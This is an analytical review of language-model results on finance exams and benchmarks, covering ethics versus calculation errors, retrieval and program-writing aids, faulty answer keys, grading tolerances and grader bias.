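By December 2025, the pattern on professional exams had changed. At CFA Level I, the six reasoning models that Patel and colleagues tested made one mistake in 258 answers on quantitative methods and 55 in 486 (11%) on ethics. The table shows error rates at Level II, all with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Ethics (24 questions) | Quantitative methods (12) | All topics except ethics (152) |
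|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54% | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 0% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 46% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 21% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0% | 6% |

Patel and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study that found that quantitative topics were the main weakness. But the results for quantitative methods are weak evidence of a reversal, because GPT-4 also made no mistakes on those 12 questions. The exam has also changed, and only 39.5% of the Level I questions on quantitative methods now require a calculation, compared with 70.5% in the 2023 study by Callanan and colleagues.

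The last column gives better evidence. About 47% of the Level II questions outside ethics require a calculation. GPT-4's error rate was 31% on the non-ethics questions and 25% on ethics, while GPT-5's was 6% and 17%. Ethics became the weak point mostly because the models improved much more on the other topics.

The size of the weakness is uncertain. With only 24 questions, GPT-5's true error rate on similar ethics questions could plausibly be between 7% and 36%. All six reasoning models did worse on ethics than on the other topics at both levels, but they answered the same questions, so a few unusually hard or disputable ones could have affected them all. At Level III, Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 ethics questions right, while Claude Opus 4.1 missed five.

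### Why ethics questions are hard

Ethics questions require no arithmetic, but the solver must apply conditional rules to a long story. In one case, an analyst sells a computer model, accepts a hotel upgrade, considers recommending an airline's shares after limited research, and puts two clients in touch with each other. The solver has to work out which rule governs each event.

GPT-5's answer to the question about the sale treated consent as relevant and noted that the employer had already seen the model. According to Patel and colleagues' answer key, its mistake was about when the rules require written consent.

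A solver can often tell that a calculation has gone wrong, for example when the result matches none of the options, but can rarely tell with an ethics question. The options here were that nobody had broken the rules, that only the supervisor had, or that both had, and a solver could argue plausibly for more than one of them.

One example can't establish that models are too strict. If they are, the reason may be that caution sounds ethical. Researchers could check for excess strictness by counting how often models flag a violation where the answer key has none, and how often they miss one that the key includes.

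Choosing between plausible statements is also a problem outside ethics. One Level I question requires picking the most accurate statement of a theorem by Modigliani and Miller, which holds that, without taxes, borrowing doesn't change a company's total value. GPT-5 chose the statement that a rising cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt. The answer key gives the statement that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases.

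Both statements are true under the theorem's assumptions. If a company without debt must earn 10% and then finances half its value with 6% debt, its shareholders require 14%, because 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 14% = 10%. GPT-5 rejected the answer key's option because it associated that statement with the theorem's second proposition, so its mistake, if it was one, was about which true statement the examiners preferred.

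### Results from 2026

FinExam-10K provides a larger but less direct test. Lin and colleagues classify 44% of all items as requiring judgement or fine distinctions, and 20% as calculations with numerical options. Among the 372 context-complete Hard items, the shares are 53% and 6%. This suggests that judgement is now the main difficulty.

But much of the shift comes from leaving out the incomplete Hard items, of which 46% are calculations and 21% require judgement. If those shares hold for all incomplete items, calculations make up about 11% of the complete items and judgement questions about 52%. By that estimate, calculations are less common among the Hard items than expected, but judgement questions are not noticeably more common. The 17 models' average accuracy on the complete Hard items was also similar across question types, at 17% to 22%.

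On the median complete Hard item, 92% of the models' wrong answers were the same option, compared with the 61% expected if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Shared misconceptions could explain this agreement, but so could skilfully written wrong options or errors in the answer key. Random arithmetic mistakes would be less likely to produce it.

At least some models that do well on exams still struggle with longer calculations. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on quantitative methods at CFA Level II, but solved only 42.1% of the FinMathBench problems that link four formulas. CFA questions have to be short enough for a candidate to answer in a few minutes, so they can't test accuracy over very long calculations.

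## Does giving a model formulas or a calculator help?

Researchers can find out why a model gets problems wrong by giving it formulas or a calculator and checking whether its score rises. If the model solves more problems when the prompt contains the right formula, it probably didn't know the formula or hadn't thought to use it. If a calculator raises the score, the model was making arithmetic errors.

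A score that stays the same is harder to interpret. The model may already have known the formula, or the added text may have helped on some problems and caused errors on others. Some answers also change by chance when a model gets a different prompt or a second attempt.

### People with books

Zhao and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with people. Four participants attempted 50 FinanceMath problems, first without books and with a three-hour limit, then with books.

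| Group | Without books | With books and internet | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76% and 70% | 94% and 90% | 19 points |
| Non-experts | 54% and 62% | 86% and 82% | 26 points |

On a second pass with books, the experts corrected about 70% of their mistakes and the non-experts about 62%. The non-experts then did better than the experts had done without books. But the second pass also gave everyone more time, and people often catch mistakes when they recheck their work. To measure the effect of the books alone, the researchers would have needed a group that got the extra time but no books.

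### Definitions for models

In the oracle setting, researchers give the model the knowledge that annotators marked as relevant to each problem. This shows roughly how much a perfect search of the knowledge bank could help. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested this setting on 200 FinanceMath problems, along with several imperfect searches that each added three entries to the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Llama-3-70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
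|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.5% | 47.5% |
| Definitions that the model wrote itself | 29.0% | 48.5% |
| Entries that share keywords with the question | 30.0% | 44.5% |
| Entries close to the question in meaning | 32.5% | 49.0% |
| Entries close in meaning to the model's own definitions | 33.5% | 52.0% |
| Entries that annotators marked (oracle) | 37.5% | 54.5% |

With the right definitions, Gemini solved a net 14 more problems, but it still got 91 of the 200 wrong. So either missing definitions were only a small part of its difficulty, or it often couldn't apply the ones it was given. Most of the smaller differences in the table are two to six problems, which could easily be chance because the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary between attempts.

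Zhao and colleagues compare Gemini's 54.5% with the experts' 92%, which they mistakenly describe as a closed-book score. Even as an open-book comparison, it is uneven because the experts could search the whole internet, where they might find worked examples, while Gemini got a few short definitions.

Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on four models with XFinBench's knowledge bank. The oracle entries helped most of the models, but both searches they tried lowered the score of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. They report that only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, improved consistently. It gained more than the other models on most of the five capabilities. Across the models, the gains were largest on terminology, but GPT-4o did slightly worse on forecasting questions with the added text.

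The entries may partly explain these mixed results. XFinBench's entries are passages copied from textbooks, and the median entry is more than three times as long as the median question, while FinanceMath's definitions are about as long as its questions. Longer passages contain more material that is irrelevant to the problem.

Definitions also can't fix every kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 questions that GPT-4o got wrong even with the oracle entries. Most of the calculation mistakes were reasoning errors, such as rounding too early, that had little to do with those entries.

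### Formulas as code

Each Python function in FinanceReasoning's library comes with notes on when it applies. Tang and colleagues tested the functions on the benchmark's 238 hard problems, with GPT-4o answering by writing programs and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning in words.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Ten passages from the encyclopedia | 81.9% | 82.8% |
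| Three functions that match the question | 90.8% | 85.3% |
| Up to three functions, with a model writing the search query and judging relevance | 91.6% | 87.0% |

With the best search, GPT-4o solved a net 20 more problems and passed the 89.1% that o1 scored without the library. The encyclopedia passages slightly lowered both models' scores, even though the functions come from the same articles. Unlike a function, which contains little besides the calculation, ten passages include a lot of text that the solver doesn't need.

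One problem shows what a function can add. A fund's return beat its benchmark by 10 percentage points in domestic shares and 4 points in bonds, and fell short by 3 points in international shares. The question asks how much value the choice of securities added. DeepSeek-R1 weighted these differences by the benchmark's holdings:

0.35 × 10% + 0.35 × 4% − 0.30 × 3% = 4.0%

The retrieved function uses the fund's own holdings, and with it DeepSeek-R1 got the answer in the key:

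0.50 × 10% + 0.30 × 4% − 0.20 × 3% = 5.6%

Tang and colleagues use this case to show how a lack of financial knowledge causes errors, but analysts use both methods. Those who use the benchmark's weights report the other 1.6 points separately as an "interaction" effect. The function may have helped mainly by revealing which convention the answer key follows.

This advantage could be common in FinanceReasoning, because its new problems come from functions in the same library. Tang and colleagues count only 82 of the 238 hard problems as coming from older datasets. For the other 156, a search could return the exact function the question was based on. GPT-4o's gain of 8.4 points is therefore probably larger than it would be on problems from elsewhere.

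### Rescues and harms

Lin and colleagues carried the method over to FinExam-10K. They used the same two models and compared each answer with the one the model gave without help. A rescue is a wrong answer that becomes right, and a harm is a right answer that becomes wrong. With *R* rescues and *H* harms among *N* questions, the net gain in percentage points is

Δ = 100 × (*R* − *H*) / *N*

For DeepSeek-R1, retrieval corrected 505 wrong answers but made 538 correct answers wrong, a net change of 100 × (505 − 538) / 10,198 = −0.32 points. The researchers also tried a wider search that followed links between related functions, such as those from the same article.

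| Model and search | Rescues | Harms | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, basic search | 505 | 538 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, wider search | 509 | 500 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4o, basic search | 427 | 557 | −1.27 |
| GPT-4o, wider search | 527 | 660 | −1.30 |

DeepSeek-R1's results are consistent with no effect, but GPT-4o's losses are too large to be due to chance. Missing case descriptions don't explain GPT-4o's losses, because its score also fell by 1.18 points with the basic search on the context-complete items.

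A better explanation is that most of the questions didn't need a formula, since only a fifth are calculations with numerical options. In the basic search for GPT-4o, a model checked the retrieved functions for relevance and kept none for 69% of the questions. On those questions, the wider search added three functions anyway, which lowered accuracy by 1.10 points. Where the check had kept exactly one function, accuracy was 2.92 points higher with the wider search than with that function alone. On context-complete items this gain was only 1.78 points, which could be due to chance.

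Retrieving text that suits the exam may work better. Yao and colleagues report substantial improvements on mock exam questions, particularly complex ones, when models are given passages from the official CFA curriculum. The model first summarised the question and listed keywords, and the search then returned five passages from the curriculum for that topic. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, so the difference from FinExam-10K is probably due more to the text than to the model. The curriculum covers the concepts and rules that the exam tests, including ethics, whereas a library of formulas is of little use for an ethics question.

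### Using retrieval selectively

If retrieval helps on some questions and hurts on others, a model could use it only where it is likely to help. Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical rule on the 5,110 public questions to make this choice. GPT-4o first answers by writing a program, without retrieval. The rule then scores how likely retrieval is to turn a wrong answer into a right one, using 27 features of the question and this first attempt, such as the exam level and whether the program ran. If the score is at least 0.68, the answer with retrieval replaces the first one.

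On the 5,088 held-out questions, the rule chose retrieval 404 times. This corrected 55 wrong answers and made 35 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 20 questions. Accuracy rose from 70.83% to 71.23%, a gain of 0.39 points before rounding. If the rule made no difference, a change this large would still occur about 4% of the time, so the gain is at best narrowly distinguishable from chance.

Even those 20 questions may not all be due to the retrieved formulas. The rule can apply when a program fails to run, and trying again without the formulas might have fixed some of those programs. Comparing the results with a second attempt without retrieval would settle this.

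GPT-4o could in principle gain much more, since a rule that picked a right answer whenever any of its attempts had produced one would have added 7.46 points across the full benchmark. But this figure includes lucky guesses, because several attempts at a three-option question will often include the right option by chance.

### Why stronger models gain less

A model that already gets most questions right has few mistakes to repair and many right answers to spoil. Suppose its accuracy is *a*, and retrieval repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones. Retrieval raises the score only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ah*, or equivalently if

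*r* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

In Lin and colleagues' basic search, DeepSeek-R1 started at 79.75%, so *r* had to be at least 3.9 times *h*. Retrieval corrected 24.5% of its wrong answers and made 6.6% of its right ones wrong, a ratio of 3.7, just below the threshold. For a model with 96% accuracy, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the context-complete items, the ratio would have to exceed 24. Retrieval wouldn't necessarily hurt a stronger model, which might also be harder to confuse, but the retrieved text would have to be very reliable.

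Experiments with solution outlines support the same conclusion. *FinCoT* (Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,032 CFA-style questions. The prompts included step-by-step outlines, written as text flowcharts, of how experts approach nine areas of finance.

| Model | Question only | Structured reasoning, no outlines | Structured reasoning with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
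| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 88.2% | 88.2% | 87.2% |

The first two are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Of the 17.3 points Qwen3-8B-Base gained, 15.3 came from a prompt that only asked for reasoning and an answer in separate marked sections, while the expert outlines added the other two. The version that already reasons at length gained nothing from the marked sections and did slightly worse with the outlines.

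For Qwen2.5-7B, adding the outlines erased half of the gain from structured reasoning. The model scored between 67.5% and 69.3% when the prompt included the outline for only one area, so the amount of text seems to have been part of the problem.

### Programs instead of arithmetic

Researchers can help a model with arithmetic as well as knowledge. In program-of-thought prompting, the model writes a program and a computer does the arithmetic. Comparing this with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in words, should show how much calculation errors lower a model's score. Writing a program raises scores on some benchmarks and lowers them on others. Each cell gives the chain-of-thought score first and the program-of-thought score second.

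| Model | FinanceMath | FinanceReasoning, hard problems | XFinBench, calculations without a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9% → 67.0% | 65.6% → 83.6% | 47.0% → 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.8% → 60.3% | 51.7% → 70.2% | 39.6% → 28.4% |
| o1 | – | 81.1% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 51.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on XFinBench to programs that failed to run, and o1's programs failed more often than those of most other commercial models. A program that crashes gives no answer, even if its financial reasoning is sound. If o1's programs would have solved 62% of the problems but one in six of them crashed, its score would fall to about 52%, close to its actual score.

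Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in FinanceMath. Models whose programs ran less than 60% of the time did worse when they wrote programs than when they reasoned in words. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, scored 31.4% with words and 10.8% with programs. When more than 80% of a model's programs ran, its score depended mainly on its reasoning. Researchers should therefore report how many programs ran, because a weakness in programming can otherwise look like a weakness in finance.

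The effect on XFinBench also depends on the scoring. Zhang and colleagues write that programs lowered the scores of most models. On calculations without a table, 14 of the 18 models did worse when answers had to match the key exactly, but with the 0.5% tolerance, nine did worse and nine did better. A likely reason is that programs often return unrounded numbers, which don't exactly match a rounded answer key.

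### Where programs help most

Writing programs helps models most when the calculations are long. Tang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4o's score by 18 points on hard problems but by only about one point on easy ones. On FinanceMath, writing programs raised GPT-4o's score from 45.8% to 75.0% on quantitative problems but lowered it from 69.4% to 60.3% on accounting problems, where the older GPT-4 Turbo also did worse. Accounting problems are often hard because the model has to choose the right rule, and going straight to code may give it less opportunity to reason about that choice.

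Writing programs does little to improve a model's score on exams with few calculations. On the full FinExam-10K, GPT-4o scored 69.15% with an ordinary prompt and 69.37% when it wrote programs.

Reasoning models also have less to gain from writing programs, because they already use much of their answer to check their calculations. On FinanceReasoning's hard problems, writing programs raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 2.1 points and lowered the smaller QwQ-32B-Preview's by 1.7. Programs can also reduce cost. GPT-4o used about a third as many tokens when it wrote them, while DeepSeek-R1 used about the same number either way.

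### Separating calculation from programming

Zhao and colleagues also tested a calculator that didn't require the model to write code. The model reasoned in words as usual, then GPT-3.5 turned the working into a single mathematical expression, which a computer evaluated. Because the reasoning stays the same, any improvement should come from more accurate arithmetic. The researchers concluded that models, especially open ones, still had trouble with complex calculations. However, GPT-3.5 could copy an expression incorrectly, and a long solution may not fit into one expression.

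Tang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 work out how to solve each problem and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn that reasoning into a program, ignoring any numbers DeepSeek-R1 had calculated. On the hard problems, this raised the score from 83.2% to 87.8%, a net gain of 11 problems that shows the value of exact arithmetic. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.3% when it wrote its own programs, so adding the second model gained only six problems, which could be chance.

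A mortgage problem shows why exact arithmetic matters. Someone borrows $250,000 for 30 years at 3.75%, and the task is to find how much of the loan the borrower repays in the first 12 months. The correct remaining balance is $245,403.05, so the answer is $4,597. DeepSeek-R1 used the right formula but calculated a balance of $245,366.50, which gave $4,634. Its balance was 0.015% too low, but the final answer was 0.8% too high, four times the allowed error. Claude's program gave the right answer.

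A program can do the arithmetic correctly and still calculate the wrong thing. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check its own programs' results on 369 hard, context-complete questions for implausible signs, units and sizes. It changed 47 answers, of which 11 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. The check gave the model no new financial knowledge, and the computer had already done the arithmetic.

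These comparisons all involve models from 2025 or earlier, and researchers controlled whether the model could use a computer. When a model can run code freely, prompting it to reason in words no longer guarantees that it does its own arithmetic. A calculation score for such a model is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which tools it could use.

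## How much do answer keys and grading rules change a score?

A model can solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, the question has two reasonable readings, or the grading rule is very strict. A loose rule can also give credit for a wrong method. These effects can change the gap between two models, and sometimes their order.

### Correcting older test sets

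To build FinanceReasoning, Tang and colleagues first checked the public part of FinanceMath and three test sets from BizBench, a 2024 collection of business and finance problems. Two of the BizBench sets adapt FinQA and TAT-QA.

| Test set | Items | Answer keys corrected | Questions clarified | Share of items changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceMath, public problems | 200 | 15 | 45 | 30.0% |
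| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 14.2% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 9.7% |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 14.9% |

One of the wrong keys in FinCode concerned a five-year bond with a 6% annual coupon. An investor buys it for 89.4535 per 100 of face value and sells it after four years. Interest rates fall to 8.5% soon after the purchase, and the task is to find the investor's annual return. The four coupons, reinvested at 8.5%, grow to

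6 × (1 + 1.085 + 1.085² + 1.085³) = 27.237

and the bond sells for 106 / 1.085 = 97.696. The investor ends up with 124.933, so the annual return is (124.933 / 89.4535)^(1/4) − 1 = 8.71%.

The original answer key was 3.77%. The program behind it calculated the coupon as 6% of the purchase price, then subtracted the coupon from the price instead of adding it to the proceeds. As printed, the program gives 1.99%, which doesn't match the key.

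Other questions were based on a sound calculation but worded unclearly. One in CodeTAT-QA asked for the change in total cost of revenue between 2019 and 2018. The cost fell from 51,896 to 48,881, so a natural answer is −3,015, but the key was the percentage change, −5.81. Tang and colleagues rewrote the question to ask for a percentage.

Some of their repairs are less convincing. One CodeFinQA question was about debt due in 2006, although the table starts in 2007. They changed it to the total due in 2011 "as a percentage". The table lists $338.5 million for that year, and the key is 9.562%, which is that amount divided by all the company's obligations, but the question doesn't specify that denominator.

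The new problems in FinanceReasoning can be just as debatable. In one, an employee joins a share purchase plan with a 15% discount, buys 200 shares "at a purchase price of $40 per share" and later sells them at $55. In the answer key, $40 is the price before the discount, so she paid $34 a share and gained $21 × 200 = $4,200. DeepSeek-R1 took $40 as the price she paid, which gives $15 × 200 = $3,000. Tang and colleagues count this as the model's error, but its reading is at least as natural as theirs.

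In another question, a fund buys soybean futures (contracts to buy at a fixed price later) at 865 cents. Three months later, when they trade at 877 cents, it replaces them with contracts priced at 883 cents. It also earns 0.15% in interest. DeepSeek-R1 added the gain of 12 / 865 to the interest and answered 1.537%. The answer key also subtracts 0.684% for the higher price of the replacement contracts, which gives 0.853%. Exam candidates learn this formula, but the fund doesn't lose money simply by buying new contracts at the market price.

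Zhao and colleagues keep the answers to the other 1,000 FinanceMath problems private, so neither Tang and colleagues nor other outsiders can check them for mistakes. If errors are as common in those answers as in the public ones, about 75 are wrong, and a perfect solver would score only about 92.5%. The public sample is small, so the number of wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 120.

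### How wrong keys hide differences

A wrong answer key lowers a model's score only on problems the model would otherwise have got right, so strong models lose more marks than weak ones. Suppose 7.5% of keys are wrong and no model matches them by luck. Two models that can solve 98% and 90% of the problems would then score 90.7% and 83.3%, so the gap would shrink from 8 points to 7.4. Ambiguous questions can obscure more of the difference between models, because the mark may depend on which reading a model happens to use.

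Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a model without R1's reasoning training, before and after the corrections.

| Test set | V3, before | R1, before | R1's lead | V3, after | R1, after | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceMath | 58.5% | 71.0% | 12.5 | 59.5% | 83.5% | 24.0 |
| CodeFinQA | 61.8% | 60.9% | −0.9 | 85.4% | 87.4% | 2.0 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 89.2% | 89.6% | 0.3 | 91.7% | 93.8% | 2.1 |
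| FinCode | 80.9% | 83.0% | 2.1 | 87.7% | 95.7% | 8.0 |

R1's lead on FinanceMath grew from 25 questions to 48, but the researchers had also made the grading stricter. The new rule checks units and signs, which the original ignored, and allows an error of at most 0.2%.

Wrong keys alone explain little of the change. If R1's true lead was 24 points, 15 wrong keys would have cut it to about 22. Even if the 60 changed items had shown no difference between the models, a 24-point lead on the other 140 would have given R1 an overall lead of about 17 points (0.7 × 24), which is still larger than the original lead of 12.5.

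R1 must therefore have gained unusually many marks on the repaired questions, or V3 must have lost marks that R1 kept under the new rule. V3's score rose by only two questions, which would make sense if it gained some marks from the repairs and lost almost as many to the stricter grading. Grading the new answers under the old rule as well would separate the two effects.

On CodeFinQA, both models improved by more than 23 points under stricter grading, although only 14% of the items changed. Even if every changed item had gone from wrong to right, at least 9 points would remain unexplained. Much of the rest probably comes from instructions that Tang and colleagues added about units, percentages and decimal places. Without such instructions, a model might write 0.058 where the key has 5.8.

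### Exact match and tolerances

Benchmark makers also have to decide how close a numerical answer must be to the key. BizBench accepts an error of 1%, XFinBench 0.5% and FinanceReasoning 0.2%. If the key is $1,000, an answer can be off by up to $10, $5 or $2.

Zhang and colleagues report XFinBench scores both with exact matching and with the 0.5% tolerance. The table shows results for calculation questions that don't include a table, with the models reasoning in words.

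| Solver | Exact match | Within 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 63.8% | 77.6% |
| o1 | 34.2% | 62.0% |
| o1-mini | 29.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.2% | 39.6% |

The grading rule greatly affects how o1 compares with GPT-4o and the experts. Its lead over GPT-4o grows from 4 points by exact match to 15 with the tolerance, while the experts' lead over o1 falls from 30 points to 16. The smaller o1-mini is slightly behind GPT-4o by exact match but 5 points ahead with the tolerance.

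About 45% of the o1 answers that were close enough didn't match the key exactly, compared with 18% of the experts' answers. Calculators probably helped the experts avoid rounding errors.

Exact matching marks answers wrong for rounding that has no practical importance. In the XFinBench item about an investment that pays $4,600 a year for 15 years, the key is $39,373.60. A solver who rounds the value of $1 a year from $8.5595 to $8.56 gets $39,376.00, which exact matching marks wrong although it differs from the key by only 0.006%. The 62.0% figure is therefore a much better estimate of how many of these problems o1 could solve.

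### When early rounding decides the mark

Rounding matters more when the last step is a subtraction, as in the mortgage problem. Another FinanceReasoning problem asks for the price of an option to sell a share for $140 in six months. The share now costs $150, the interest rate is 2% and the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price varies, is 25% a year. The standard Black–Scholes formula gives

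price = *K*e^(−*rT*) × *N*(−*d*₂) − *S* × *N*(−*d*₁)

Here *K* is the $140 selling price, *S* the current share price, *r* the interest rate and *T* the time in years. The two *N* terms are probabilities from the normal distribution, calculated from these figures and the volatility. Without early rounding, the formula gives $49.90 − $44.44 = $5.46. The next table shows the result if the solver rounds the two probabilities first.

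| Probabilities rounded to | Calculation | Price | Error | 1% tolerance | 0.5% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimal places | 138.607 × 0.3600 − 150 × 0.2962 | $5.47 | 0.18% | Right | Right | Right |
| Three decimal places | 138.607 × 0.360 − 150 × 0.296 | $5.50 | 0.73% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Two decimal places | 138.607 × 0.36 − 150 × 0.30 | $4.90 | 10.3% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

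The solver uses the right formula every time. DeepSeek-R1 answered this problem with $5.44, which Tang and colleagues attribute to excessive rounding. The answer is 0.37% too low, so it is wrong under their tolerance but would be right under XFinBench's.

R1 made another mistake, with a different cause, in pricing a two-year bond that pays €1,000 at the end. The interest rate is 8% in the first year, and investors require an extra 0.4% for the risk that rates will change. The answer key adds this premium only in the second year, when the rate is uncertain. R1 added it in both years and answered €851.30 instead of €854.47, which is also 0.37% too low.

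A 0.5% tolerance accepts both answers and a 0.2% tolerance rejects both, so neither distinguishes the rounding error from the conceptual one. Changing the problem's premium from 0.4% to 4% would help, because using it in both years would then make the answer 3.6% too low, which all three tolerances would reject.

### Grading written answers

Written answers leave more to the grader's judgement. In the July 2025 study by Shetty and colleagues of CFA Level III, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded written answers to 11 cases worth 149 points in total. It was instructed to grade strictly, award only whole points and give partial credit only where the grading guide allowed it. RiskReason's rule is stricter, giving an answer credit only if every field is correct.

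Most of the leading scores came from a setting in which each model wrote three answers to a question, rated them and submitted the one it rated highest. The printed rating prompt includes the reference answer. If the researchers used it as printed, the models could see the correct answer when choosing which attempt to submit, an advantage exam candidates don't have.

The advantage was probably small for most models. Written scores averaged 60.4% with this method and 57.4% when models answered once, and some of that gain may come from the step-by-step reasoning the method also required. A prompt that told models to plan their own reasoning had a larger effect, lowering the average to 46.3%.

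### Human and model graders

Shetty and colleagues then had a certified CFA Level III grader mark all 989 answers from the 23 models, so the two graders can be compared on the same work.

| Model | Graded by GPT-4.1 | Graded by a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.2% | 79.9% | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2% | 78.5% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 81.9% | +5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2% | 83.2% | +8.0 |
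| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 68.5% | +14.1 |
| Average of all 23 | 62.8% | 68.4% | +5.6 |

GPT-4.1 and the human grader gave the same mark to about 70% of the answers, but the human grader scored 20 of the 23 models higher overall. o4-mini ranked first under GPT-4.1's grading but third under the human's, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The choice of grader could determine whether a weaker model reaches the 63% threshold. Models without reasoning training averaged 69.4% on the multiple-choice part. If GPT-4.1 had received that score, its overall result would have been 61.9% with its own marks and 69% with the human marks.

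Relative to the human grader, GPT-4.1 graded its own answers more harshly than any other model's. This is only one case, but it gives no sign that GPT-4.1 favoured its own answers.

Shetty and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 gave lower marks because its instructions were strict and the reference answers were shorter than the models' answers. The only human grader may also have been lenient. A second human grader would show how often two people disagree on the same answers.

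The researchers also tried automatic measures of text similarity, but these were poor substitutes for a grader. Among the leading results they list, o4-mini's top-scoring answers were the least similar in meaning to the reference answers. Palmyra-fin, the model with the lowest written score, had the most overlap in wording.

### Do model graders prefer long answers?

In the December 2025 study by Patel and colleagues, o4-mini graded the written answers without a human check. It received the case, the question, a reference answer and a grading guide, with instructions to follow the guide exactly but also to consider the quality of the reasoning and the clarity of the writing.

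Patel and colleagues warn that model graders tend to prefer longer answers that sound thorough, even if less precise, and may miss subtle logical mistakes. They suspect this preference explains part of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on written questions.

| Model | Level III multiple choice, without → with chain-of-thought | Level III written, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.8% → 80.3% | 86.6% → 92.0% |
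| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% → 86.4% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Grok 4 | 78.0% → 78.0% | 71.2% → 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75.0% → 74.2% | 73.4% → 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.1% → 81.8% | 70.8% → 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | 73.5% → 75.0% | 71.8% → 71.8% |

Four models gained between 4 and 9 points on the written questions and much less, if anything, on multiple choice. A grader that rewards length would produce this pattern, but the steps may also have helped the models reach better answers or earned points that the grading guide gives for working. Some gains also aren't much larger than the variation between results. Claude's written scores, for example, had standard deviations of 3.1 and 4.8 points.

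To test whether o4-mini favors longer answers, the researchers could shorten the answers without removing content and have it grade them again. If the marks fell, some of the original marks must have been due to length alone. A human grader would still need to check the reference answers, because mistakes in those also affect the marks. The reference answer to the private equity question with the unexplained profit figure may contain such a mistake.

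### Questions that every model gets wrong

Multiple-choice questions avoid these grading problems, but their scores still depend on the answer key. All 17 models that Lin and colleagues tested on FinExam-10K got the same 188 questions wrong. Of those questions, 141 lack a case or table needed to solve them, while the other 47 include all the context needed. Every model chose a valid option each time, so formatting errors can't be the reason.

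On 41 questions, all 17 models chose the same wrong option. The paper's main text is ambiguous about whether these are 41 of the 47 complete questions or 41 of all 188. If they are 41 of the 47, the models were almost always unanimous on the complete questions. Either way, agreement is common on the wider set of complete Hard questions. At least one model got 369 of those wrong, and on 148 of the 369, every model that erred chose the same option.

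A shared misconception, a tempting distractor or a faulty key could explain the agreement, as on the other Hard questions. A question may also have two defensible answers, like the one about Modigliani and Miller's theorem.

A few faulty keys would be enough to produce this result. The reviewers corrected 36 keys, or 0.35% of the benchmark, and the 47 questions are 0.6% of the complete items. The rate of wrong keys in FinanceMath's public problems was more than ten times as high, although those problems are of a different kind.

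The wide spread in the models' scores is another reason to suspect the answer keys. The 17 models score between 56% and 96% on complete questions. Models that differ this much will usually agree on an easy question, and if its key is wrong, they will all be marked wrong for choosing the same option. A misconception could have the same effect only if it misled the best models as reliably as the worst.

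Faulty or disputable keys are therefore the first thing to check on the unanimous questions, but they are a less likely explanation for most of the other Hard questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the key on 203 of the 372 complete Hard questions, including many that weaker models missed, so those questions probably require knowledge the weaker models lack.

An expert could settle much of this by answering the 47 questions without seeing the keys. This check matters most for scores on hard questions. If all 47 keys were wrong, removing those questions would raise Gemini's score from 54.6% to 62.5% on the complete Hard items, but only from 96.0% to 96.6% on all complete items.

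### Answer position

The order of the options may also affect the results. Option A is correct for 44.7% of the 188 questions that every model missed, compared with 29.9% of the whole benchmark. That is 84 questions instead of the expected 56, too large a difference to be chance.

Lin and colleagues also report that the models chose B in 39.0% of their answers to these questions. This is weaker evidence of a preference for B than it seems. By definition, every model got these questions wrong. Because A is so often correct, more of the wrong answers have to be B or C. If the other correct answers were spread evenly across the remaining options, models with no preference would still choose B about 34% of the time.

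On the complete Hard questions, the models chose A too rarely and C too often, so they don't seem to favour one letter. They may choose the first option less often when they are uncertain. But the excess of A keys could also come from the data, for example if an error in converting the questions made A the default key.

Reordering the options would help separate these explanations. If a model keeps choosing the same letter, position is driving its answer, but if it keeps choosing the same text, a misconception or a faulty key is the more likely cause. Lin and colleagues plan to add such tests in future versions.

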